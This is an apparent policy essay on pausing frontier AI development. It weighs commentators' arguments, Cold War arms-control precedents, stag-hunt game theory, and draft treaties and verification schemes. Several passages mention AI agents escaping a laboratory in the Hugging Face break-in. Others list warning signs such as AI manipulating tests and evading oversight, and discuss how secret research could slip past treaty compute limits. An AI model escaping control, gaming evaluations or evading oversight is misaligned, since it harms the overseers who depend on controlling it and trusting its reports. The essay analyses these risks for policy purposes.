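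Irving replies that Alexander argues against a weak version of the proposal, and that Alexander admits this late in the essay. Irving thinks the objections apply to a company that stops for good and dismisses its staff, but not to one that keeps its researchers, moves them to alignment and resumes if nobody joins the pause. This seems right for companies, since a rule for when to resume is the plan for failure that Alexander finds missing. It is a weaker answer to his point about resignations, because an employee who has left cannot simply resume work.

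Zvi Mowshowitz concedes more in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), where he says Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause probably won't happen, so much of the hope lies in the fallback. But he denies that the two compete as directly as Alexander thinks. He accepts that the fallback would suffer if everyone followed SURA, but thinks a few more people following it could help or hurt the fallback, and he expects the reasonable versions to help. He also thinks it obvious that people who leave major laboratories and raise the alarm have an effect. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic shortly before Amodei's September essay is consistent with this, though the Hugging Face break-in had already given Amodei a reason to write.

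Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a different objection. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) compares the fallback with an American technology entrepreneur's openly jingoistic call to win the race. He finds the tone very different but the plan almost the same, namely that because powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, we should build it first. He holds Alexander to a rule from Alexander's own older essays, to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. Nearly every developer believes it is one of the good ones, so if all of them race for that reason, they will create the race they all fear.

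Buterin claims only medium confidence, and he defends a narrower version of SURA than the one Alexander attacked. In Buterin's version, an employee of a reckless company leaves and publicly explains why. His test shows the fallback's weakness, since a Chinese laboratory could adopt the same plan and regard the Americans as the careless side. The test is less useful for deciding what to do once others have refused to cooperate, because a company that stops does not bring about the safety of a world in which everyone has stopped.

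Alexander made much the same point in his reply, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length. His first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree, but he rejects the idea that the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

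Ben Pace thinks these comparisons leave out what is peculiar about AI, and he offers three others. In the first, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. The government should arrest both. In the second, two countries race to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity with extinction, and one of them is doing so only to get ahead of the other. In the third, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because it has more upstanding people than its competitor.

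The two sets of examples assume different kinds of danger. Ukraine's army does not threaten to destroy Ukraine, so it makes sense to want the better side to be stronger, whereas a doomsday device threatens everyone no matter who builds it. Pace's first two examples also concern what a government should do when it has power over both groups, which is similar to the position of states that can enforce a global pause. A company has power only over itself, so the doomsday device is the fairer comparison for Alexander's question.

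### Whether to refuse whatever others do

A moral claim underlies this dispute: nobody may build something that might kill everyone, even if others will. Mowshowitz opens his reply with this claim. He says he is not a deontologist, someone who judges actions by moral rules instead of by their results, but he thinks that building such a thing clearly breaks a moral rule and that anyone who carries on needs a very good reason.

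Someone who follows this rule can reach a different answer from someone who wants the lowest total risk. In the invented example without a pause, the leader has a 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 chance of causing a catastrophe itself, and the total risk from both developers is 0.22. If the leader stops for good, its own contribution falls to zero, but the rival is certain to get there first and the total rises to 0.40. The leader should therefore stop under the rule, but continue if the aim is to minimize total risk. If the leader were as dangerous as the rival, with both at 0.40, the total would be the same whether or not the leader stopped, so minimizing total risk would give it no reason to break the rule.

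The answer therefore depends partly on whether careful companies are much safer, and the evidence on that is mixed. It also depends on how likely a technology must be to kill everyone before the rule forbids it. Almost nobody would forbid a technology with a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", so he can accept some version of the rule and keep building. Lifland thinks that making the risks that small will take many years of work, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate, so for both of them the rule applies now.

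A defender of the rule can also argue that its simplicity is valuable. People in a race easily convince themselves that they are the careful ones, and a flat prohibition leaves them less room to do so. That is a strong reason for an individual to refuse to take part, but it is harder to apply to a government, which has a duty to protect its citizens, including from what foreign developers build.

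### Is a promise to resume credible?

The designs that begin with a halt protect the leader only if it really would start again. If others doubt that it would, rivals can wait and overtake the leader, and its investors and employees may leave.

A company's promise to restart if its rivals don't stop is fairly easy for them to believe. Restarting can win back sales and standing, so the company needs no contract to make it follow through. OpenAI and Anthropic both largely restarted after their halts in the summer of 2026. Rivals have more reason to doubt a promise to stay stopped. But if a company said it stopped because its next model might escape control, it could hardly resume just because a competitor had not stopped. It would do better to say from the start that it had stopped to get others to stop too, and to give a date for reviewing the decision.

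*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent AI progress has depended on growing investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. Restarting without that momentum would be difficult, so a pause would probably mean an AI winter, a long period without much funding or progress. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

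They are both writing about AI development as a whole. If only one company stops, the boom can continue without it, and investors can move their money to its rivals. Grace may well be right that someone will always build AI, but that doesn't help a company that hoped to resume in first place. Irving's idea of moving staff to products does help, because the company keeps its customers and engineers. A pause of a few weeks or months is also unlikely to drive many investors away, but a pause with no end date might.

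The same features weaken the pause as a signal. If a company keeps its staff, its revenue and the freedom to restart, a sceptic in Beijing will notice how little it has given up. A government that wanted to persuade China might have to accept a halt that requires companies to give up more, and a greater chance of losing ground if the talks failed.

### Acting on ambiguous evidence

Alexander wants companies to agree to pause if others do, which seems easier than asking one to stop first. Irving disputes this because an order to stop training is much simpler to carry out than a conditional promise. To keep the promise, a company has to decide whether its rivals have really stopped, or would stop if it did, and the evidence will usually be too ambiguous for companies to tend to act on it.

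But Irving's own exit rule requires a similar judgement, because the company has to decide whether its pause has led others to pause, which can be difficult. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 after OpenAI had. Anthropic had also had incidents of its own, though, and might have stopped anyway. If OpenAI had been following Irving's rule, it could not have told from the outside whether its pause had led Anthropic to pause.

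Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival has stopped training, and then sees no new model from it for two months. A rival that has stopped will release nothing, let us say, and one that is still training has a 50% chance of releasing nothing in that time. The chance that the rival has stopped is now

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

After two months of silence from the rival, the chance that it has stopped training is still not far from 50%. Real evidence could be less reliable, since a rival that has stopped may release a model it finished earlier, and one that has not may keep its new models secret. If an evaluator inside the rival, who is right 95% of the time, reported that training had stopped, the chance would rise from 30% to about 89%. Amodei's first step could help Irving's design in this way, but not with companies that refuse to admit evaluators, which are likely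 to be the ones a careful company worries about most.

Irving's approach still has an advantage over a conditional promise because the two have different defaults. While the evidence is unclear, a company that has promised to stop once others stop will keep training, whereas one that has already stopped will stay stopped until its review date, and others can respond to what it has done. After that date, commercial pressure will push the company to treat unclear evidence as a reason to restart. Restarting limits the damage to the company, but it also means that a rival's real but poorly documented pause could end for no good reason.

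Lifland's condition is harder to check because it depends on the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. Officials who want to resume will find signs that the Party is determined to race in almost any setback. Alexander's fallback needs the best information, because the companies have to know how far behind the nearest careless rival is while everyone has reason to hide their progress. If they mistake a two-month lead for a six-month one, the rival will overtake them before they finish their alignment work.

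### A pause in one field

The New York Times reported that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for a much narrower pause, on their cryptography research. Only a small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

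The two companies did not announce a pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This familiar objection to stopping alone is stronger here than for AI development in general, because whoever finds a weakness first can warn the people who rely on the code and help them replace it before an attacker finds the same weakness. A pause by the two companies would give attackers elsewhere time to catch up.

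The case for the NSA's request is that knowing a code's weakness helps people exploit it, and a widely used code takes a long time to replace. But that is mainly a reason to control who learns of a discovery, which the companies say they are doing. The NSA would also have let a small team continue the research. The agency has its own interest in secrecy, since it could use an undisclosed weakness against foreign targets. Even if the companies halted their own research, they would still need safeguards to prevent customers from using the same models to search for weaknesses.

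## When one side has held back before, did its rivals follow?

A developer that stops first has to guess how its rivals will respond. Governments and scientists faced the same uncertainty when they stopped testing nuclear weapons, making biological weapons or running risky experiments. In one case the rival made its own cuts within eight days, and in another it refused to follow for 19 months.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

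At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests, whatever others did. It had finished its most extensive series of tests only days earlier, so at first it gave up very little. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that the announcement still put Washington under great political pressure. That summer scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries then carried out last-minute tests, including the Soviet Union, which resumed testing despite its March announcement.

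The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates the joint halt in nuclear testing from November 1958 to September 1961. No treaty required it. Time reported that the Soviet Union said in 1959 it would not resume testing until another country did. When the American commitment expired at the end of that year, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume but promised to announce it first, according to *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*. Meanwhile, American weapons laboratories continued all their work short of explosions.

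Military leaders on both sides wanted to test again, and Khrushchev gave in first. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and by the end of October it had exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons. Kennedy ordered underground tests within days but held off testing in the atmosphere until the following spring. This gave the Soviet Union a head start of almost eight months in atmospheric testing, though it had also matched American restraint for almost three years. Both sides then tested more often than they had before the pause. From 1953 to 1958 the three nuclear powers had held 231 atmospheric tests, or about 39 a year. In 1961 and 1962 the two superpowers alone set off more than 200 weapons, some of them underground.

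In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, which proposed a way to reverse an arms race called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. A government keeps its nuclear weapons throughout but makes small concessions that would not leave it open to attack. It announces each concession in advance, invites its rival to respond in kind, and carries it out on schedule where the rival can see it, even if the rival has not replied. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government retaliates only to the same extent. Osgood expected a suspicious rival to dismiss the first concession as a trick, so he wanted governments to keep making small concessions of different kinds for some time.

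Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested this in the laboratory. They had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each group or individual faced one of four programmed opponents. The GRIT opponent stated its general intention, announced its choices and retaliated somewhat when exploited. Another used its announcements to deceive. Lindskold's experiments generally favoured GRIT, but his players learned after every round what the other side had done, and governments often can't find that out about their rivals.

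Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, and his speech of 10 June 1963 was close to what it recommended. He pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and added, "We will not be the first to resume." According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he said he hoped the pledge would help to achieve a treaty, and the two governments agreed on a hotline ten days later. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Khrushchev praised the speech to the American negotiator on 26 July. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

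The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had just completed a large number of tests, could continue testing underground, and could drop the pledge if anyone else tested in the air. Other conditions also favored an agreement. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, Kennedy and Khrushchev were already exchanging secret messages, and Khrushchev may have wanted a treaty to isolate China. The United States had also proposed much the same partial ban three times since 1959.

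A ban on all nuclear tests failed because the two sides could not agree on inspections. American officials first asked for 20 a year on Soviet territory, then came down to 8 or 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 6 or even 5. The Soviets would not go above 3. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. So the superpowers gave up only the tests that they could replace with underground ones and that each could verify the other had stopped. Underground testing became routine, while France and China kept testing in the atmosphere.

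### Gorbachev's test ban, refused and then matched

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to join. He renewed the halt several times and kept to it for about 19 months, but the United States tested throughout. In December 1985 he offered to admit American inspectors if the United States stopped too. Until then, Time wrote, the Soviets had kept foreigners away from their most sensitive military sites for 25 years. Also in December, Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security.

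*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) gives several reasons why the United States refused to join Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium. The United States was still building a new generation of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet programme had slowed, so a joint halt would have held back the Americans more. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests. Some officials suspected that Gorbachev was trying to stop the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defence. Others remembered Khrushchev's return to testing in 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again". Gorbachev also wrote to Reagan only a day before announcing the moratorium publicly, so American officials thought he wanted publicity and did not expect an agreement. When he extended the moratorium in August 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test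 Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported that Washington was still citing the difficulty of verifying it.

*Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1986) is a secret memo from seven senior Soviet officials, including the foreign and defence ministers. They noted that the United States had carried out 23 tests since the Soviet halt began, and warned that holding back any longer might harm Soviet security. But they thought the halt had brought great political benefits and wanted to keep them. They therefore proposed to resume only after the first American test of 1987, to test about as often as before, and to stop again at any time if the United States did. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after an American test that month.

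The Soviet halt to nuclear testing is the closest precedent for the plan in which an AI company stops, invites others to follow and restarts if they don't. The exit rule worked, and the Soviet Union eventually resumed testing. There is little sign that the 23 tests changed the military balance, since each side already had thousands of warheads and could survive falling somewhat behind. The halt also helped revive talks that led to joint measurements of nuclear tests in 1988 and the ratification of two older testing treaties in 1990.

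By 1991 the response was very different. An attempted coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He was prepared to act without a Soviet response, but he sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and telephoned him before going on television. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar cuts. Many of Gorbachev's senior advisers doubted the American offer was genuine. A Soviet official estimated that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles, which may have helped to persuade them.

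The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) credits these exchanges with taking perhaps 17,000 short-range nuclear weapons out of service, the deepest nuclear reductions so far. No treaty has ever limited these weapons, and neither side could properly check the other's compliance. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivals reciprocate only what they can verify.

Gorbachev's reply also included a new one-year halt to nuclear tests. This time it prompted members of Congress to propose an American halt, which became law in October 1992. Bidgood and Revill report that the United States has kept to it since. Gorbachev had made nearly the same offer before, but by this time the Cold War was ending and the United States had largely finished building its new weapons, so it had much less reason to test.

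### A treaty the Soviet Union broke

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defence, such as vaccines. He gave up little, because his National Security Council had judged the weapons' value for retaliation "not great" and the United States kept its nuclear arsenal and chemical weapons. Scientific advisers had told him that germs act slowly, are unreliable in the field and deteriorate in storage. He also faced protests over the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

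The United States then tried to show that its renunciation was sincere. From July 1971 it destroyed its stocks and converted its factories in public, and it invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted site. Soviet diplomats had meanwhile stopped insisting that chemical and biological weapons be treated together. The two countries released identical draft treaties in August 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Judged by its diplomatic results alone, the American renunciation was one of the most successful unilateral steps of the Cold War.

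The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that hid much of the work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The treaty had no inspection system that could have exposed it earlier.

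In a 2023 article, the R Street Institute used Soviet cheating as an example against a unilateral AI halt. The example fits that argument only partly, because the Soviet Union broke an agreement that both sides had signed. It counts at least as much against unverified treaties, which many supporters of an AI pause would also reject. It is also unclear whether the Soviet Union would have ended its decades-old programme if the United States had kept its biological arsenal. A scholar at the Russian Academy of Sciences later told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances, whatever the United States did to prove them. Publicly destroying particular stocks cannot show that no others exist.

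### When scientists and their funders stopped

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would splice in DNA from viruses, including ones that cause cancer. They also proposed an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The roughly 140 participants agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards matched to the risk of each experiment, but continued to rule out the most dangerous kinds.

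As far as anyone knows, academic researchers observed the moratorium. It delayed some of them in a competitive field, but only by about seven months, and everyone knew a meeting was coming. Most depended on public grants and on publishing their results, so anyone who ignored the moratorium would have had to hide the work or face colleagues' anger. There was hardly any industry yet to object. But the moratorium could not restrain people who never meant to publish, and Biopreparat was preparing to use the same techniques for weapons.

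The US government imposed a narrower pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading between mammals, and asked researchers with existing grants to pause such work voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted 10 of them. In 2016 the NIH also decided that the pause didn't cover coronavirus experiments it was funding in Wuhan, provided the researchers stopped if a hybrid virus grew much faster than its parent. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing such projects one by one.

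Other governments did not adopt a matching pause, and researchers with other funding could carry on. But the US government had mainly wanted time to write rules for its own grants, so the case is weak evidence about whether a serious effort to get others to pause too would have worked. It is more informative about the difficulty of defining what a pause covers. Officials had to judge in advance which experiments would make a virus more dangerous, and they ended up exempting almost half the projects they had stopped.

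### What decided the response

| Case | Could others detect cheating? | Did the rival still want the activity? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test halt, 1958–61 | Usually, except for small underground tests | Yes | Matched for nearly three years, then abandoned |
| Atmospheric pledge, 1963 | Yes | Less, with underground tests available | Treaty within two months |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Rarely | The Soviet military did | Treaty, secretly broken |
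| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Usually, though Washington had doubts | Yes | Refused |
| Short-range weapons, 1991 | Poorly | Much less | Matched in eight days |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | In published research | Yes, but it could wait | Observed until the conference |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Only in work the US paid for | Yes | Not matched |

A rival's own desire to stop seems to matter more than its ability to detect cheating. The biggest cuts, in 1991, were among the hardest to check, and the United States refused to join the 1985 halt even with an offer of inspectors. Detection matters more for whether restraint lasts once a military wants to end it. The Soviet Union could not have hidden a return to large atmospheric tests in 1961, but it secretly broke the biological weapons treaty for two decades.

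Visibility did not help much in a more recent case either. In 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites. The promise is easy to check because such tests scatter debris, but Russia and China have not joined. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Tong Zhao thinks a sensible measure can now meet more opposition from Moscow and Beijing if Washington proposes it than if a third country does.

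Bidgood and Revill recommend steps that are costly and hard to reverse, because they are better evidence of good faith. An exit rule conflicts with this advice because it makes a pause easier to reverse. Reagan's officials distrusted the 1985 halt partly because the Soviet Union could end it overnight. But Kennedy's pledge succeeded even though it was just as easy to reverse, so a reversible step can work when the rival is already looking for an agreement.

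Osgood's method has a mixed record too. The 1963 speech fits it well. Bush's 1991 cuts succeeded even though they were sweeping and Osgood advised starting small. In 1985 Gorbachev did much of what Osgood advised, including persisting without a reply, but the United States still did not stop. His persistence did gradually reduce Western distrust, according to the political scientist Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill quote. Osgood's advice to keep making small concessions makes more sense for a government that wants to change how its rival sees it than for one that needs a matching halt within months.

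It can also be hard to tell why a rival has held back. In 2019 Russia said it would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region where the United States had not done so first, and it ended the promise in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, another contributor to the annex, argues that the promise slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, but he notes that Russia may simply have lacked the industrial capacity to build many of these missiles. India and Pakistan, by contrast, have not tested nuclear weapons since 1998, despite having no treaty on testing and building up their forces.

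These cases do not give a reliable success rate. Three of the seven (43%) succeeded if we count only restraint that lasted as long as the parties intended, and five (71%) if we count any matching step, including the treaty the Soviet Union broke. Even if the seven were a random sample with four clear successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. They are not a random sample, because people remember the dramatic cases and several of the cases influenced each other. For example, Khrushchev's return to testing made Reagan's officials suspicious 24 years later. Bidgood and Revill give a similar warning about their own three cases, which all involve the same two superpowers.

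### How AI research compares

Frontier AI training resembles nuclear testing in that developers need the results for their next design but can keep working between runs or tests. Eisenhower's laboratories went on designing weapons after testing stopped, and an AI company that halts its large training runs can keep looking for better algorithms. A rival might therefore respond to a halt in training as the superpowers did in 1961, by preparing quietly and then moving fast. The main difference is that a nuclear explosion shakes the ground and, in the air, spreads fallout, whereas a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. AI companies also have customers waiting for the results, which nuclear laboratories did not.

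Falling behind may be more dangerous in AI than in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union could refrain from testing while the United States carried out 23 tests because its existing weapons still deterred an attack. A country that paused AI development would be in a similar position only if its existing models and armed forces could protect it from a rival's better models. They might not be able to if the first developer to reach a dangerous capability determines the risk for everyone.

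The 1991 withdrawals are an encouraging precedent for limits on things both sides can do without, but not for a general halt. Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral steps are more likely to succeed once weapons development has levelled off, and AI development is far from that point. A narrower promise, such as not training models to design pathogens, might have better prospects. A government that regards those models as a threat to itself gives up little by joining, and Nixon's decision was easy for the same reason.

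The same decision shows how such a promise could fail. Biological research can serve medicine or weapons, and an AI model can often help with both defence and attack. A developer could also delete one copy of a model in front of witnesses and keep another. Public deletion would therefore be even weaker evidence than emptying a weapons factory was in 1971, unless outsiders could also check the developer's computers.

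The leading AI companies somewhat resemble the scientists of 1974. Only a handful of organisations work at the frontier, many of their researchers know one another, and some of them signed the letter on pacing. But Berg's colleagues were mostly waiting to publish papers, while the AI companies compete for customers and investors and keep much of their best work secret. The 1974 delay was short and ended with a meeting. OpenAI's two-week halt is more like that delay than like an open-ended ban.

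A funding pause like the one in 2014 would have little effect on companies that pay for their own research, so a government would need a law or the companies' consent to stop their work. Like the NIH, it would also have trouble deciding in advance which work to include, because a new model's capabilities are hard to predict.

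## What would make rivals accept the same limits?

In the historical cases, governments tended to match a rival's restraint when they had little left to gain by carrying on. Two tables from game theory show why the remaining gain matters. In each, two countries choose whether to pause AI development or race. The first number in a cell is the outcome's value to the country choosing the row, and the second is its value to the rival. The numbers are invented.

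In the first table, racing while the other side pauses is worth 5.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Race | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, because a country that races gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each instead of the 4 each they would get by pausing, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Lindskold and Collins used in the laboratory. Trust does not solve this problem, because a country certain that its rival would pause would still do better by racing.

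In the second table, racing alone is worth only 3.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Pausing is now the best response to a rival that pauses, though racing is still the best response to one that races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so pausing is better when p is above two thirds. A country in this position already wants the agreement and needs only enough confidence that its rival will keep it.

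### Which game are they playing?

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, the philosophers Babic and Wong (2026) argue that AI is a stag hunt, because one country's use of a model does not stop another from using it, and both gain if they avoid mistakes such as overestimating a threat and escalating. The argument is good for explaining commerce but weaker for military power, which is useful mainly when a rival has less of it. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from military power and reach a view close to the first table. They think each state will use AI to reshape the world order in its own favour, and that the United States should go as fast as it can.

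Treasury Secretary Bessent sounds as if he agrees with them, but his remarks only mean that pausing alone would be terrible. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and in September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). If pausing alone is worth −10 instead of 0 and the rest of the second table stays the same, the game is still a stag hunt, though pausing is the better choice for the United States only if it is more than 92% sure that China will pause too. Someone who fears losing above all else can still want a mutual pause, but will ask for very strong verification.

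The belief that AI could escape human control can turn the first game into the second, because an escape would endanger both countries. Suppose each country's expected loss is 2 if either or both race. In the first table, the payoff from racing alone then falls from 5 to 3, below the 4 from pausing together. The payoff from pausing alone falls to −2, and the payoff from mutual racing falls to 0. The result is a stag hunt, again with a threshold of two thirds. If the danger is greater when both race, raising each country's expected loss to 3 in that case, the threshold falls to one half.

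Fear of AI gives a country a reason to limit its own developers only if it believes they could cause a disaster too. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to care, since a rogue AI that caused chaos in China could threaten its rule. It adds that the Party probably fears a hurried American laboratory more than its own companies, which it thinks it has under control. If so, a Chinese pause would remove little of the danger Beijing sees, and Beijing would most like limits on American developers and none on its own. Amodei's claim that American companies carefully prevent risks that Chinese projects will run gives Washington the same reason to want limits only on its rival, so both governments can fear AI and still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

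The Center for American Progress therefore wants the United States to open talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and let Chinese officials ask questions. This seems sensible, because learning how agents escaped from a rich and experienced laboratory might persuade those officials that it could happen in Chinese laboratories too.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

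Most people who call for reciprocal limits say little about what the parties would sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft. The agreement would stop progress, perhaps for decades, towards AI that is smarter than people at every mental task, but people could keep using existing models.

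Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which form its first Executive Council and can admit other powerful states to it. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want as many members as possible, but give the two leading powers most of the control so that the rules can change quickly.

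The treaty limits training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations. It bans runs above 10²⁴, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The ban starts at a tenth of PauseAI's 2024 limit, so companies would keep using models far larger than any they could legally train.

These limits are enforceable only if the coalition knows where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is more than a hobbyist would spend, but a small company or university department could afford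 it.

Inspectors inside the facilities would first try to tell whether chips were training a new model or running a finished one. At first, they would need ongoing physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do much of this checking and allow more kinds of safe use.

Better algorithms could make models more capable even if no training run grew larger, so the draft also restricts research that advances frontier AI or that would make the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, and an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

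Countries that stay outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and on the machines that make them. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could move from diplomacy to sanctions and visa bans, and then to other ways of disrupting the project. These measures could work against a small country, but the United States and China could not force each other to comply without risking a war. The main penalty between them would be the end of the agreement and a return to racing.

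Scher and colleagues admit that the political will is missing. They thought their measures would be technically sufficient in late 2025 but expected advances in AI to weaken them. One such advance has probably arrived, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Finished models running on legal chips could now do much of the research that the treaty forbids people to do, and interviewing people would not reveal it. Inspectors would have to know what the models were working on as well as whether the chips were training or running them, and checking this would expose far more of a company's or army's secrets.

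### Agreeing in advance when to brake

Wagman (2026) proposes a much narrower pact in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She does not expect the two governments to agree on privacy, censorship, military use or the values AI should serve, and she thinks a permanent global speed limit is unrealistic. But neither gains from losing control of systems that copy themselves, evade oversight or help someone make a biological weapon. She wants them to agree on early signs that such capabilities are approaching, and on which development steps both would then slow or stop.

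Her possible signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more skilful attempts to manipulate tests, a sharp increase in compute use, and methods that make it harder for people to see what an AI is doing. Developers could work at full speed until the signs appeared, so each side would give up less when it signed. That makes the pact easier to accept than the draft treaty. It is somewhat like a conditional pause that both sides agree on beforehand.

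However, it is harder for inspectors to check than the number of chips in a building, because only a company's own records show how much of its research AI has taken over. A developer close to the agreed level would also have a reason to measure carelessly. Wagman grants that the evaluators Amodei proposes placing inside companies would not show Washington whether Beijing was complying, or show Beijing whether Washington was. She considers perfect verification impossible and aims for a high enough chance of detection, and serious enough consequences, that keeping the agreement is a better choice than cheating.

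The Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group Wagman once chaired, sets international standards against money laundering. It works without a treaty. Its members assess one another, and it publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks in those countries then find it harder to do business abroad. This shows that mutual inspection can work between governments that distrust each other. It is weaker evidence that punishment would work, because a listing hurts a small economy much more than it would hurt the United States or China.

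### What inspectors can check

Large training runs are hard to hide completely. They need thousands of expensive chips from a small number of suppliers, and those chips need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Satellites can photograph construction, utilities know who uses the power, and chipmakers know how much they have sold. Inspectors who compare these records can find discrepancies even if no single record is reliable.

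Algorithms leave almost no trace of this kind. A new training method can fit in a short file, and researchers can test many ideas on a few chips. If secret research halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after five years a run just under a limit of 10²⁴ operations could match what takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations today. Treaty members would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to guess by how much.

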